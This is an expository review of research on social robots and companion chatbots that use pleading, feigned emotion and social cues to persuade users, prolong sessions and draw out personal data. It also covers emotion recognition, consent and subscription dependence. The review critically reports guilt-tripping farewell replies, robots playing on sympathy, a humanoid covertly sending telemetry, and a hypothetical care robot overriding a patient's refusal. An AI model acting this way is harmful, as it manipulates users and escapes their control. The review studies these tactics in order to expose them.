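In an earlier experiment, a robot begged to stay on, and every participant switched it off. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used iCat, a 38-centimetre robot whose motors move its eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. Participants partnered with it to play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes. The robot made either good or poor suggestions, and it was either agreeable, asking whether it might suggest something, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

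The stakes sounded much higher than in Horstmann's laboratory, because participants had read in advance that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot immediately began to beg. The switch was a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as they turned it, in imitation of the computer HAL's death in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They could turn the dial back, and nobody pressed them to continue.

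All 38 people in Bartneck and colleagues' final analysis switched the robot off, but they took longest when it had been both capable and agreeable as they played with it. They took 34.5 seconds on average with that robot, 17.7 with one that was agreeable but played badly, 15.3 with one that played well but was disagreeable, and 11.8 with one that was neither capable nor agreeable. Only eight people met the capable, agreeable robot, and the researchers ask readers to treat the results with great care.

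Thirteen of 43 people spared Nao while nobody spared iCat, most likely because Bartneck's participants had an instruction and Horstmann's had an option. An order gives people a reason to act and someone else to hold responsible, so they feel less at fault for the robot's distress. Horstmann and colleagues describe another of Bartneck's experiments that fits this explanation. It repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience with a robot in place of the person supposedly receiving electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage at the experimenter's urging, though many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

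If that is right, Horstmann's result is the better guide to how an adult responds to a companion robot at home, because no experimenter is present. Bartneck's may be closer to how a child responds when her father has just told her to turn a toy off.

The times from the two experiments can't be compared directly. Bartneck measured from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", which included time when the robot was begging. Horstmann started timing only once Nao had finished speaking. Because every iCat begged, Bartneck's experiment also can't show what effect the begging had. It does suggest that people take longer to switch off a robot that has behaved pleasantly, which is the opposite of what Horstmann found.

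### Appeals to feeling, to evidence and to rank

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat tested emotional appeals on the question of how many jelly beans were in a jar, which, unlike whether to switch a robot off, had nothing to do with the robot's feelings.

In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2019), 200 people estimated the number of beans in a jar after two robots had each suggested a different number. The robots used ten persuasive strategies. According to the University of Toronto's engineering news service, these included telling participants they would be idiots to ignore the robot's guess and asking them nicely to use it. In the logical strategy, the robot said that its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans and pointed repeatedly at the jar as if counting. Saunderson expected this strategy to work best, but the emotional strategy,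 in which the robot said it would be happy if the person used its guess, did slightly better.

A follow-up supports that narrow lead, which may mean little on its own because the first study was exploratory and compared ten strategies. In *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2022), one robot made either the emotional or the logical appeal while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional appeal influenced people's answers significantly more than the logical appeal or the neutral behaviour. Age and gender made no significant difference. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than those in the life sciences and humanities, so a technical background doesn't seem to protect people from this influence.

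This is an unusually clear case of using a feeling in place of a reason. A robot with a working camera might well have useful information about the jar, but its happiness has no bearing on how many beans are inside. Alberts and colleagues later objected to the use of almost the same sentence to win consent from reluctant users. Saunderson has since become more critical of the design. He and two others developed the four levels of claimed humanity described earlier, and Babel and colleagues place the happy robot close to the top level, where a machine openly claims emotions it cannot have.

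A more charitable reading is that the participants acted reasonably. Someone who has no idea how many beans are in a jar can choose between two guesses by pleasing the robot without giving up a considered opinion. The experiments show that an emotional appeal can tip a decision people don't feel strongly about, and many of the decisions a home robot might try to influence, such as whether to play one more game, are of this kind.

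University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes a study in which the humanoid robot Pepper tried to change 32 people's answers in difficult tests of attention and memory. Pepper persuaded them less when the researchers introduced it as the one in charge than as a helper of equal standing. It also did better by offering money than by threatening to take money away. Even so, Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that most people facing the robot in charge were following its hints by the end.

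The sample of thirty-two people is small, but the result fits the argument that a companion robot gains influence by seeming weak. People are less likely to question a robot's right to influence them when it has just said it would be sad than when it gives them orders.

### Four tactics that people already recognise

Alberts and colleagues asked what people think of such treatment in everyday life, which none of these experiments did, although the systems were mostly phone apps and self-checkout machines rather than robots. In August 2022 they asked 80 smartphone users, mainly in Britain, Canada and Ireland, for examples of automated systems that had spoken to them in ways they disliked. Eleven of these people then kept diaries of irritating notifications for up to a week, making 125 entries in total, and took part in interviews and workshops.

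Alberts and colleagues sorted the manipulative examples into four tactics:

| Tactic | What the system does | Survey respondents | Diary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on emotions | Acts sad or disappointed, or makes users feel bad about themselves | 21% | 10% |
| Being pushy | Gives orders, shouts or nags | 26% | 20% |
| Mothering | Fusses like a worried parent | 8% | 5% |
| Passive aggression | Hints at disapproval through sarcasm or tone | 6% | 0% |

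The researchers had asked for bad experiences, so the percentages show which tactics came to mind, not how common each one is. Mothering came up much more in the interviews, where six of the 11 people mentioned it.

Playing on emotions is the tactic closest to Nao's plea. Respondents described apps that told users they would be missed or that seemed hurt when ignored. One respondent admitted to feeling sad about "hurting" an app but insisted on the right to ignore it. This person knew the app had no feelings and resented it for making them feel responsible anyway.

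A machine can be pushy without acting hurt. One woman felt shouted at by a self-checkout machine that repeatedly told her to remove her shopping. Others felt hurried or watched. Mothering can be gentler but still unwelcome. A bedtime reminder made one respondent feel bad about not being ready for bed, and another compared this kind of message to "a parent you can't chat back to". Mothering can also be a sales technique. A game sent one participant a worried face, asked whether she was stressed and suggested that she take a break and play.

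The clearest example of passive aggression came from the language app Duolingo, where one cartoon character wrote to say that another character felt ignored and had sent her. Most of the other complaints of this kind included no concrete example, so this category is less well supported than the other three.

Sadness and sarcasm make users feel that they have wronged the system, while nagging and fussing mostly just make refusal more tiresome. A robot could use all of these tactics with its body as well as its voice, for example by following someone down the hall with a reminder. Care robots seem most likely to mother people, because part of their job is to remind people about meals and medicine. In one workshop, participants discussing a robot carer for older people pointed out that people who already face a lot of condescension may be especially sensitive to more of it.

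Several participants also disliked being unable to answer back. One said that with a friend who nags, there would at least be a conversation about it. Users cannot negotiate with an app. They may be worse off with a talking robot that appears to negotiate but whose replies come from the same script.

### Products that resist a goodbye

Someone who says goodbye has said that they want to leave. If a product then tries to make them stay, its maker can hardly claim to be helping them do what they intended. The best figures on this come from on-screen chatbots and may not hold for robots.

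Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI respond when a user tries to leave. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) summarise the results in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*. In 37 percent of farewells, the chatbot tried to prolong the conversation by making users feel guilty or afraid of missing out. Twenty-one percent of the responses implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot emotionally. These tactics increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

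The 14-fold increase is the largest effect, not the typical one. It is relative to what people do after an ordinary goodbye, which is probably very little, so it could amount to a few extra messages, some of which may be complaints. De Freitas and colleagues traced the effect to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, so a company could record a longer session from a customer who was annoyed throughout.

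In a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, Joshi and colleagues list 37 dark patterns that chatbots could use. They discuss how each might work but don't measure its effects. They place guilt at parting under "agents playing on emotions", a category taken from Alberts and colleagues, and add the example of Cute AI, a companion app that begged a user to stay and not to "leave cruelly". They also list "playacting", in which a chatbot pretends to have an inner life, for instance by discussing a film it claims to have watched.

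Other patterns on the list delay a user's departure without any show of feeling. Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days. ChatGPT has ended answers with a teaser for something it could reveal next. After long sessions, it has also shown a pop-up suggesting a break, in which "keep chatting" was a large black button and the option to leave was small plain text. Removing the sad messages from a product therefore might not make it easy to leave.

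Like Alberts and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues include patterns that nobody intended. They accept that some people want a chatbot that acts as if it had feelings, and object mainly to making this the default. A user who has asked for a clingy companion at least knows what to expect, but agreeing to feigned emotion during a conversation is not the same as agreeing to it when trying to leave.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several AI toys for children, including the small wheeled robot Miko 3, and reported that some acted dismayed when the user said it was time to leave. Such tests show that a toy on sale can behave this way, but not how many children stay longer because of it. Measuring that would take an experiment like De Freitas's, conducted with families.

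A toy's show of dismay probably works differently from a chatbot's. An adult can cut off a chatbot's plea by closing the app, while a child has to walk away from a toy that is still looking at her and talking. Alberts's participants all knew that a person had written the messages they disliked, but a four-year-old may not realize that a person wrote what the toy says. A parent has also usually decided that playtime is over. If the toy then looks sad, the child has to disappoint one of them, and the parent will seem unkind.

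On the other hand, small children often abandon toys for no reason, and many would probably leave a robot that acts dismayed as readily as any other toy.

### Annoyance, suspicion and refusal

Emotional pressure often fails and sometimes backfires. One of Alberts's interviewees said he would resent an app for playing on his feelings and might deliberately refuse to do something. Others called friendly messages from companies fake or creepy. The interviewees, including those who didn't find such tactics persuasive, generally agreed that systems should not use them. However, they were recalling what had irritated them, so someone who gave in to a sad notification without noticing would have had nothing to report.

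Alam, Johnston and colleagues looked for the same reaction to robots. They tested emotional and logical appeals on attitudes based on either emotion or logic, and found that some emotional appeals backfired significantly, moving people's attitudes away from the robot's position. This seems to conflict with the jelly bean result, but people rarely have an opinion about the number of beans in a jar, and an emotional appeal may work best when there is no existing opinion for it to contradict.

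People can also be suspicious of a robot that is too nice. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, asked 664 Americans to imagine looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar part of town. A robot, or in some versions a man, points out a free one. For half the participants, the robot or man also offers $10 to park there. The man pictured was Hiroshi Ishiguro. The five robots ranged from Jibo, a small home robot, to Geminoid, Ishiguro's invention and a near-copy of him.

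Offering people $10 to take the parking space made them less likely to accept it. They suspected hidden motives or a problem with the spot, and rated these suspicions at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 when there was no money. The researchers call these imagined drawbacks "phantom costs." When they controlled for these suspicions, the $10 made acceptance slightly more likely.

This is decent evidence that people don't take everything a robot offers at face value, though participants were reading a story beside a photograph, not actually trying to park a car. Such suspicion offers less protection against pleading than it first seems to. Lebrun and colleagues argue that people become suspicious when someone is generous without giving a sufficient reason. A robot that begs isn't being generous, and it does give a reason by saying it is scared or lonely. The reason is false, but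 it may keep people from wondering what the company wants.

Participants were most suspicious of Ishiguro and his robot double, and less suspicious of the four more obviously mechanical robots. They were also less suspicious of robots they found warmer, more likeable and more trustworthy. Lebrun and colleagues point out that a designer could use this to hide bad intentions. Such a designer would build something much like a small, friendly home robot.

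Thirty of the 43 participants who heard Nao's plea still tried to switch it off, and most participants in that experiment described the decision as fairly easy. Any account of emotional pressure from robots has to explain these responses. But we can't judge whether participants kept their autonomy just by whether they switched the robot off. Someone who knows exactly what the robot is may leave it on out of kindness, and so act for a reason of their own, while someone who switches it off may feel bad for hours afterwards.

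### Ten minutes in a laboratory, years at home

These experiments establish something fairly narrow but not trivial. One sentence of pretended feeling from a robot changed what some adults did within ten minutes of meeting it, even though they were in a university laboratory and had every reason to know it was a machine.

It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller at home. People might be firmer there because the stakes are higher. An owner who needs to leave for work will not stay because the robot seems sad, even if she feels sorry for it. But she may also have lived with the robot for a year, and a ten-minute session cannot test that kind of attachment or the payments that can come to depend on it. Horstmann's participants also knew that cameras were recording them, so some may have been gentler with Nao than they would have been alone.

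Compliance in the laboratory also took no effort. Participants could grant Nao's wish by doing nothing, and in the jelly-bean game they only had to write down one number instead of another. A robot at home might ask its owner to stay in the room, pick it up or start another game, all of which take some effort. The closest match to Nao's plea would be a request to leave something as it is, such as a running camera.

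Repeating a plea could make it more or less effective. We can't infer from 30 percent of people giving in once that an owner would give in on 30 percent of evenings. Perhaps the same 30 percent would give in every night and the rest never would. One of Alberts's participants found notifications less appealing as more of them arrived, and owners might soon ignore a nightly plea. Or it might wear down someone who had refused it the first twenty times. Horstmann and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment in people's homes and studying what happens when someone switches a robot off after every session.

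The other gap is that Horstmann's and Bartneck's participants were mostly young and came from universities, whereas companies sell companion robots largely for children and older people. A student who feels sorry for Nao is told in a debriefing what the experiment was about and then goes home, but a child whose toy pleads usually gets no explanation unless a parent happens to be listening.

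## How robots collect emotional data through social cues

The social cues that make a robot hard to refuse also bring people close to its sensors and give them a reason to talk. For example, a toy programmed to protest when a child says goodbye needs its microphone on to detect the goodbye, and the microphone also picks up whatever else the child says. Some of the data a robot collects this way is affective data, meaning data about a person's feelings. The person may disclose these feelings, or software may infer them from the person's face, voice, touch or behaviour.

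Andriella and colleagues describe a personalised robot in three layers: what it observes, what it infers from that, and what it changes about its behaviour. Adding the cue that prompts a person to respond, and the decision about where to store the result, helps show where social cues come in.

### One greeting, step by step

Suppose Ruth, the 74-year-old with the companion robot, comes home an hour later than usual. The robot rolls to the door, looks up and asks whether she had a nice afternoon. She bends down, strokes its head and says, "Not really. My sister's ill." A neighbour who carried her shopping says goodbye from the doorway.

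The greeting lets the robot record Ruth's face from the front, at close range, while she is talking. A camera on the hall ceiling would mostly film the top of her head. Andriella and colleagues similarly contrast smart-home devices, which record passively, with robots, which can approach people and draw information out of them.

| Sensor | What it records | What software might infer |
|---|---|---|
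| Camera | Ruth's face, the hall, the neighbour | Her identity and mood, and who visits her |
| Microphones | Her words, pitch and pauses, and the neighbour's voice | Sadness, family illness, the neighbour's sex and rough age |
| Touch sensors | One short stroke on the head | Affection, or less of it than usual |
| Distance and motion sensors | How fast she approached and how long she stayed | Tiredness, stiffness, interest in the robot |
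| Clock and activity log | Her return, an hour late | Her routine, and a break in it |

The software then combines these readings into a label, perhaps "sad" with a probability of 70 percent. The robot might delete the recording and keep the label, store both in its own memory, or send either to the company. Deleting the recording protects the user less than it seems to, because a list of their sad evenings could reveal more than the videos would to someone who wouldn't watch them all.

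The next day the robot speaks more softly and asks Ruth about her sister. She may well appreciate this. But if the company also measures success by how long she talks, the software may learn to bring up her sister to prolong conversations.

Ruth chose to say that her afternoon had gone badly and that her sister was ill, but she said nothing about her gait, her routine or how much affection she usually shows. If a robot makes an inference she has never heard of, she can hardly correct it the way she can correct something she said. Andriella and colleagues see such inferences as the distinctive privacy harm of personalised robots. Software can combine signals from several sensors over many sessions to work out a person's health, mood and relationships, even when she never mentioned them and may not realise that anyone could know.

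They describe the harm as a loss of contextual integrity, the idea that information should travel only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. Ruth made the remark about her sister in conversation with a companion, so adding it to an advertising profile would be inappropriate even if nobody had stolen or leaked it.

### What people tell robots

People talk to robots about themselves, and they seem to say more as they get used to it. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) had 39 adults in Great Britain talk with the humanoid robot Pepper ten times over five weeks, by video call from home. In each session, Pepper asked one question about their day, week or weekend and two about a topic such as work, money, relationships or mental health. An experimenter secretly chose Pepper's replies from a short list that included "I understand"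 and "I am sorry to hear that".

The average answer grew by about two seconds and five words with each session. In the researchers' model, a typical answer roughly doubled in length, from about 20 seconds at the first session to nearly 40 at the tenth. Participants' ratings of Pepper's ability to sense and feel also rose by almost two points a session on a 100-point scale, although Pepper was still using the same stock of replies.

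Speaking time is a crude measure of disclosure, because someone can reveal more in two seconds by saying that their marriage is over than in 40 seconds about a bus journey. The experiment also had no comparison group without a robot, so people may have opened up because they had grown used to the format and would have done the same with a recorded voice. The number of sessions accounted for little of the variation in speaking time, because some people talk far more than others.

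Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a second sample. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, they repeated the procedure with 34 unpaid carers of relatives or friends. The carers' answers grew by about 2.8 seconds and 6.6 words per session. Their mood improved after the conversations, and they reported less loneliness over the five weeks, though caring felt as burdensome as it had at the start. This experiment had no comparison group either. But if talking to Pepper did help, a rule against robots asking personal questions would take that help away from people who have few others to talk to.

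The caregiver paper also mentions an earlier experiment by the same team in which people told a human more than they told a humanoid robot. So robots may not be especially good at getting people to talk, but a robot can ask questions every evening and store all the answers.

Children are a harder case because sharing secrets is part of how they make friends. *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2011 study by Cindy Bethel and colleagues in which children aged four to six readily told a robot a secret they had been asked to keep. Berzuk and colleagues go further, claiming that children tell robots secrets they would not share with an adult. Bethel's study gives little support for that, since the children were about as willing to tell an adult. Telling a robot is still different because it may record a secret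 that an adult might forget.

Robots can also seek information deliberately. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) borrowed their method from con artists. The humanoid robot iCub first asked participants private questions. It gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, then urged them to gamble their winnings. Participants disclosed sensitive information, followed the robot's suggestions and gambled.

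The researchers attribute all of this to rapport and trust. That is doubtful for the disclosures, because iCub asked its private questions before it had helped anyone find treasure. People may have answered out of politeness, or because participants in experiments usually answer the questions they are asked. The gambling is better evidence that a robot can use trust it has earned.

Wolfert and colleagues used an approach closer to small talk. They told five people they would be evaluating Pepper's conversation in Dutch, then left each of them alone with the robot while a hidden operator spoke through it. In one conversation, Pepper said it regretted that it couldn't cycle because it had no legs. It asked whether the participant had a car, then asked about their first car, which led to their date of birth. A remark about a local accent led to their birthplace.

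Speaking through the robot, the human operator obtained about one personal detail a minute, of the kind that people use to reset passwords. The details themselves were not emotional, but the robot appealed to emotion by acting sorry for itself, and participants were willing to keep it company. With five participants and a human operator, the experiment shows only that this tactic can work. A robot that talks through a language model might not need the operator.

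Pepper's remark about its legs uses a known technique in which the questioner first shares something personal. Berzuk and colleagues say that a social robot has obtained intimate information by first sharing secrets, but the study they cite, by Youngme Moon in 2000, used computers, not robots. *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) describes a test of the technique with a home robot. The researchers wrote a script in which the small robot PaPeRo-i told older people about itself, and compared its conversations with them in the ten days before and the ten days after the script was introduced. They wanted to learn what people liked so that the robot could talk to them more easily. A company could use the same script to collect preferences for marketing.

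### Inferring a feeling from a face or voice

To infer emotion from a face, software typically finds the face in an image, measures movements such as lowered brows or raised lip corners, and compares the pattern with examples labeled with emotions. Many newer systems skip the measurements and learn to predict the label directly from the image. To infer emotion from a voice, software analyzes pitch, loudness, speed and pauses.

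Emotion-recognition software often learns from examples in which actors posed the emotion or observers labeled the emotion they saw. Software trained this way learns how an emotion looks to an observer, which can differ from what the person felt.

Robots can also collect emotional data from what people say. Laban and colleagues transcribed the recordings of the first Pepper experiment with speech recognition, then used the program VADER to score each answer from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). VADER relies largely on a dictionary of positive and negative words, so it scores "I'm fine" as mildly positive even when the speaker is grieving. The topics people choose may also indicate their emotional state. Laban (2025), in *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed*, asks whether the themes people bring up over repeated sessions with a robot are related to how lonely and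 stressed they feel.

The best-known challenge to reading emotion from faces is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They asked whether people reliably make a certain face when they feel a certain emotion, whether they make that face only then, and whether the link holds across cultures and situations. They concluded that common assumptions about how people express anger, sadness and other emotions lack sufficient evidence on all three points.

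Scowling is an unreliable sign of anger. In the reviewed studies, adults scowled in only about 30 percent of the cases in which they were angry. That is above chance, so a scowl carries some information, but a robot that relied on scowls would miss most of a user's anger. It would also detect anger where there was none, because people scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

Newer tests have not settled the dispute. Damien Dupré and colleagues (2020) ran eight commercial programs on 937 videos of faces showing six basic emotions. The programs' accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 percent, and people watching the same videos were more accurate. The programs were also less accurate on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones, which suggests they would perform worse in homes, where people rarely pose.

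Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse about six million online videos from 144 countries. They found that each of 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or fireworks. But the software had learned from human raters' labels, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The study suggests that facial expressions go with situations fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that a robot can tell what a particular person is feeling.

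A robot that detects lies fairly accurately can still be wrong about most of the statements it flags. *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, Aroyo's 2019 doctoral thesis, reports that the iCub robot detected when a person was lying with 75 percent accuracy. Suppose a home robot correctly classified 75 percent of lies and 75 percent of honest statements, and 10 of every 100 things its owner said were lies. It would catch seven or eight of the lies but also flag 22 or 23 honest statements, so about three quarters of the statements it flagged would be honest.

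Such doubts are one reason the law has begun to limit emotion recognition. Even inaccurate emotion recognition can do harm, because a robot can act on a label whether or not it is correct.

### How a wrong guess can steer someone

Andriella and colleagues distinguish personalisation from two simpler processes, customisation and adaptation. If Ruth picks the robot's voice from a menu, she is customising it. If the robot speaks louder because the room is noisy, it is adapting. Personalisation begins when software builds a lasting model of Ruth's preferences, traits and habits, and changes the robot's behaviour to suit her.

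Personalised robots can do a lot of good. In one experiment, a personalised robot tutor produced larger learning gains when it was physically present than when it was only a voice or a figure on a screen. But personalisation also creates a loop, because the robot's behaviour changes how the user behaves, and the user's behaviour then becomes the data for updating the robot's model.

Suppose Ruth has Parkinson's disease, which can make a face less mobile, and the robot's software mistakes her expression for sadness. The robot lowers its voice, suggests quiet music and asks what is troubling her. After a few weeks of these questions, Ruth usually does find something troubling her. The robot records her as sad again, and its model now predicts her mood fairly well because its questions have changed how she feels.

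Andriella and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and point out that the robot's own checks won't catch it, because a model whose predictions keep coming true appears accurate. The first guesses matter most. When a robot has little data about a new user, its software may fall back on stereotypes, such as the idea that an old woman living alone must be lonely. The robot may then avoid the lively conversation that would have corrected the mistake.

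A wrong label can also steer someone without changing her feelings. If the software regularly mistakes Ruth's boredom for sadness, and she talks for longer when the robot responds with sympathy, a system built to prolong conversations will keep offering sympathy. The system only has to predict what Ruth will do next, which is much easier to check than what she feels. Barrett's objection, even if it is sound, therefore doesn't rule out this kind of influence, because the system would work just as well if the label were "state 14" instead of "sadness".

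The two cases need different remedies. A more accurate sensor might help Ruth in the first case but make things worse in the second, since a robot that could tell boredom from sadness could better tailor its attempts to keep her talking.

Nobody seems to have studied such a loop in a home over several months. Andriella and colleagues draw on expert debates, earlier robot experiments and research on systems such as recommendation algorithms, where this kind of narrowing is well documented. They ran no experiment of their own. They also expect people who live with a companion robot to gradually become less guarded about privacy. People's answers to Pepper grew longer over time, which fits that prediction but doesn't prove it. Warmth may make people less guarded from the first day, if The Conversation article on cute home robots is right that people lower their barriers for devices they feel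 fond of.

### What some products collect

Documented cases only partly fit the theory. In some, a social cue helped collect the data, but in others the robot, or only its app, recorded something unrelated to social behaviour.

Sony's robot dog, Aibo, analyses faces through its camera to recognise familiar people and learns to behave differently around them. Sony says on its American support pages that Aibo is not for sale or use in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric information that may cover such facial data. The dog's social cues are hard to separate from its data collection. An owner who wants it to greet her differently from a stranger has to let it learn her face, and when it greets her, she will naturally look at it, which lets the camera see her. Sony is open about this, and owners presumably want the greeting, but a guest who pats the dog may not know that it analyses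 faces.

The children's robot Miko 3 is closer to the pattern in the experiments. U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, reported that Miko 3 assured a tester that secrets were safe with it, although the robot's privacy policy allowed the company to keep biometric data for up to three years. A promise of secrecy is a social cue that invites disclosure, and a child has no way to check it against the policy. One exchange with an adult tester does not show how often the robot says such things or whether any child has confided in it as a result.

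Apitor, a Chinese company, sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against it over the app that controls the toys. According to the complaint, the Android version required users to turn on location sharing and included another company's software kit, JPush, which had collected children's precise locations since at least 2022. The kit's developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor had not told parents or obtained their consent, although its privacy policy said it complied with the US children's privacy law.

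Apitor agreed to a settlement with a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay. The settlement also requires Apitor to make sure that any outside software it uses follows the law. The toy gave children a reason to want the app, and their phones collected their location. This data did not concern their emotions, and no social cue drew it out.

**Unitree's G1** is a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. In 2025, researchers from the security firm Alias Robotics reported that a G1 was sending data on its sensors and the state of its systems to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. This too was plain recording that didn't depend on anyone interacting with the robot, but concealing the connections is still a case of hidden state deception.

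Wolfert and colleagues cite security research showing that attackers could break into the software that runs Pepper and its smaller relative, Nao, and stream what the robots' cameras see. An attacker who could also control a robot's speech might ask the questions that Wolfert's hidden operator asked. The robot would still have the friendly manner a company designed, but the attacker would be using it for their own purposes.

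The clearest violations in this group, Apitor's and Unitree's, did not depend on social cues, so anyone looking only for emotional manipulation would have missed them. The evidence that social cues can lead people to reveal private information comes mainly from experiments. There is little public evidence that a company has deliberately used them this way in a robot on sale.

### Why knowing the facts may not be enough

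Companies usually answer these concerns by pointing to consent, such as Ruth's acceptance of the terms when she set up the robot. Andriella and colleagues reply that people tend to consent to sensors, such as a camera or a microphone, and not to the inferences that software draws from them. Researchers also contribute to the problem, because they often don't tell participants what they hope to infer, so that participants will behave naturally. An ethics committee at least reviews their experiments, whereas no one has to review Ruth's robot.

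Berzuk and colleagues, who include lawyers as well as computer scientists, compare this kind of data collection with the law on consent, mainly in Canada. A contract requires a meeting of minds, so both sides must understand the essence of what they are agreeing to. Courts tend to assume that people who deal with each other face to face can judge whom they are dealing with. A robot undermines this assumption because a person standing in front of it can tell almost nothing about what it can detect or who receives the results.

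Medicine has a higher standard for consent. A doctor has to explain the risks so that the patient understands them, and a signature alone is weak evidence of that. Someone who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will remove a whole organ. Likewise, Ruth may agree to let the robot "learn about her" without realising that it scores her mood.

A better explanation could fix some failures of understanding, but *Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that a user may understand everything and still not be in control. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue a dull task. The experimenters had told participants they could stop at any time, yet nearly half kept obeying, many after protesting repeatedly.

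Some people obeyed the robot *because* they knew it was a machine. They assumed it couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so they saw no point in arguing. Reminding them that they were talking to a robot would not have helped, and might have made them give in sooner.

This experiment concerned obedience, and people may behave differently with their secrets. Berzuk and colleagues also mention that people's choices about their data often conflict with their stated preferences, which they take as a sign that people may misunderstand the choice. But a man who says he values privacy and then tells a robot about his divorce may have understood the choice and decided that he needed to talk. An experimenter could test the claim by telling half of a group exactly what a robot infers about them, with examples from their own first session, and comparing what the two halves disclose over the next month.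 If the informed half disclosed less, that would suggest explanations work better than Berzuk and colleagues think.

Consent is weaker because people accept the terms when they set up the robot but disclose things to it later, perhaps on a bad evening. An explanation can't fix this timing problem. Berzuk and colleagues cite Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo's argument that circumstances and design can make almost anyone vulnerable for a while, so vulnerability is not a fixed trait of certain groups.

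One suggestion is to compare companies that sell robots with bars. A bar profits from selling a product that weakens its customers' judgment, so Canadian courts have held that it must take some care of them. A company that profits from a robot that lowers people's guard might owe its customers a similar duty. The comparison is appealing, but fondness for a robot is harder to prove than drunkenness.

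Bystanders never see the terms. Ruth's neighbour said one word from the doorway and became part of a record of who visits her. Because a robot moves, visitors can't avoid its sensors as they might avoid a fixed camera. Users can also disclose information about other people. Nearly half of the caregivers who talked to Pepper lived with the person they looked after, and anyone who talks honestly about that life is likely to mention the health of the other person, who may never have met the robot.

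Andriella and colleagues note that a robot can also reveal private information just by acting according to its model. If it reminds Ruth aloud about her heart tablets while the neighbour is there, the neighbour learns something Ruth may have wanted to keep to herself, even though no data has left the house.

Parents consent on behalf of their children. Berzuk and colleagues consider a session of about 15 minutes with the humanoid robot Nao that was meant to influence an autistic boy's behaviour. His parents may see the robot as a necessary treatment and feel obliged to accept terms they cannot negotiate. The boy may think the robot is his friend and not know that it could pass on what he says. A parent's consent also can't cover all of a child's interests, because the parent may be the person the child is keeping a secret from.

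A woman with dementia may understand in the morning that the robot has a microphone and forget by lunch, so her earlier consent may no longer be informed. A recording light helps only if she remembers what it means. A relative can consent on her behalf, but she may still mind being recorded on a given day.

Inferring emotions is both more useful and more dangerous when a person has dementia. If she can no longer say that she is in pain, software that detects a change in her face or voice could get her help sooner. But her expressions may not resemble those the software was trained on. Andriella and colleagues also warn that a robot in dementia care may put the needs it infers ahead of the wishes a person states. For example, it may stay after she tells it to go away because it has inferred that she is lonely.

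## Attachment, subscriptions and the end of service

A robot that has lived with someone for a year can influence her without pleading or asking a question, because she is attached to it and could lose it. This attachment may be harmless or even good for her. It becomes emotional dependence when she relies on the robot for emotional support so strongly that she finds it hard to stop using it or refuse a request.

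### From habit to the cost of leaving

Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month for her companion robot. In the first few weeks, she could cancel without much thought. Then she gets used to its greeting at the door and starts telling it about her day over supper. The software stores her sister's name and the songs she likes. She probably comes to trust the robot more, too. Andriella and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones, and another in which, after a failure, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a smart speaker. By the end of the year, cancelling would mean losing the conversations and the stored history, and feeling that she had abandoned something.

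The company now raises the price to $35. Ruth would have refused to pay that on the first day, but now she pays it. Part of this is unobjectionable, since the robot is worth more to her than it was. But she is also paying to avoid the pain of stopping, and the company can charge for that without improving the robot. Leaving a bank is also inconvenient, but customers rarely feel emotionally attached to their bank.

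Ruth's attachment to the robot has made her less free to cancel, even though the cancel button is where it always was. She couldn't have planned for this when she bought the robot, because people can't know in advance how fond they will become of a machine. When the robot is a child's, a parent who would happily cancel her own subscription may keep paying because her daughter is attached to the robot and would cry if the service ended.

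### Whether attachment lasts

Many owners lose interest long before service ends. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (de Graaf et al., 2017) studied 70 robots placed in people's homes for six months and collected reasons for refusing or abandoning them. It concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, but useful to keep them.

Other families keep a robot after they no longer need it for its original purpose. *I Don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-year study of 19 families given a robot that helped children with reading. Eighteen still had it at the end, although the children had outgrown its lessons. Families kept charging it, displayed it in places that mattered to them or found new uses for it, such as playing music. Charging a robot they no longer needed took effort, so these families hadn't just forgotten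 to throw it out. However, people keep many things their children have outgrown, and families who volunteer for robot research may be fonder of robots than most.

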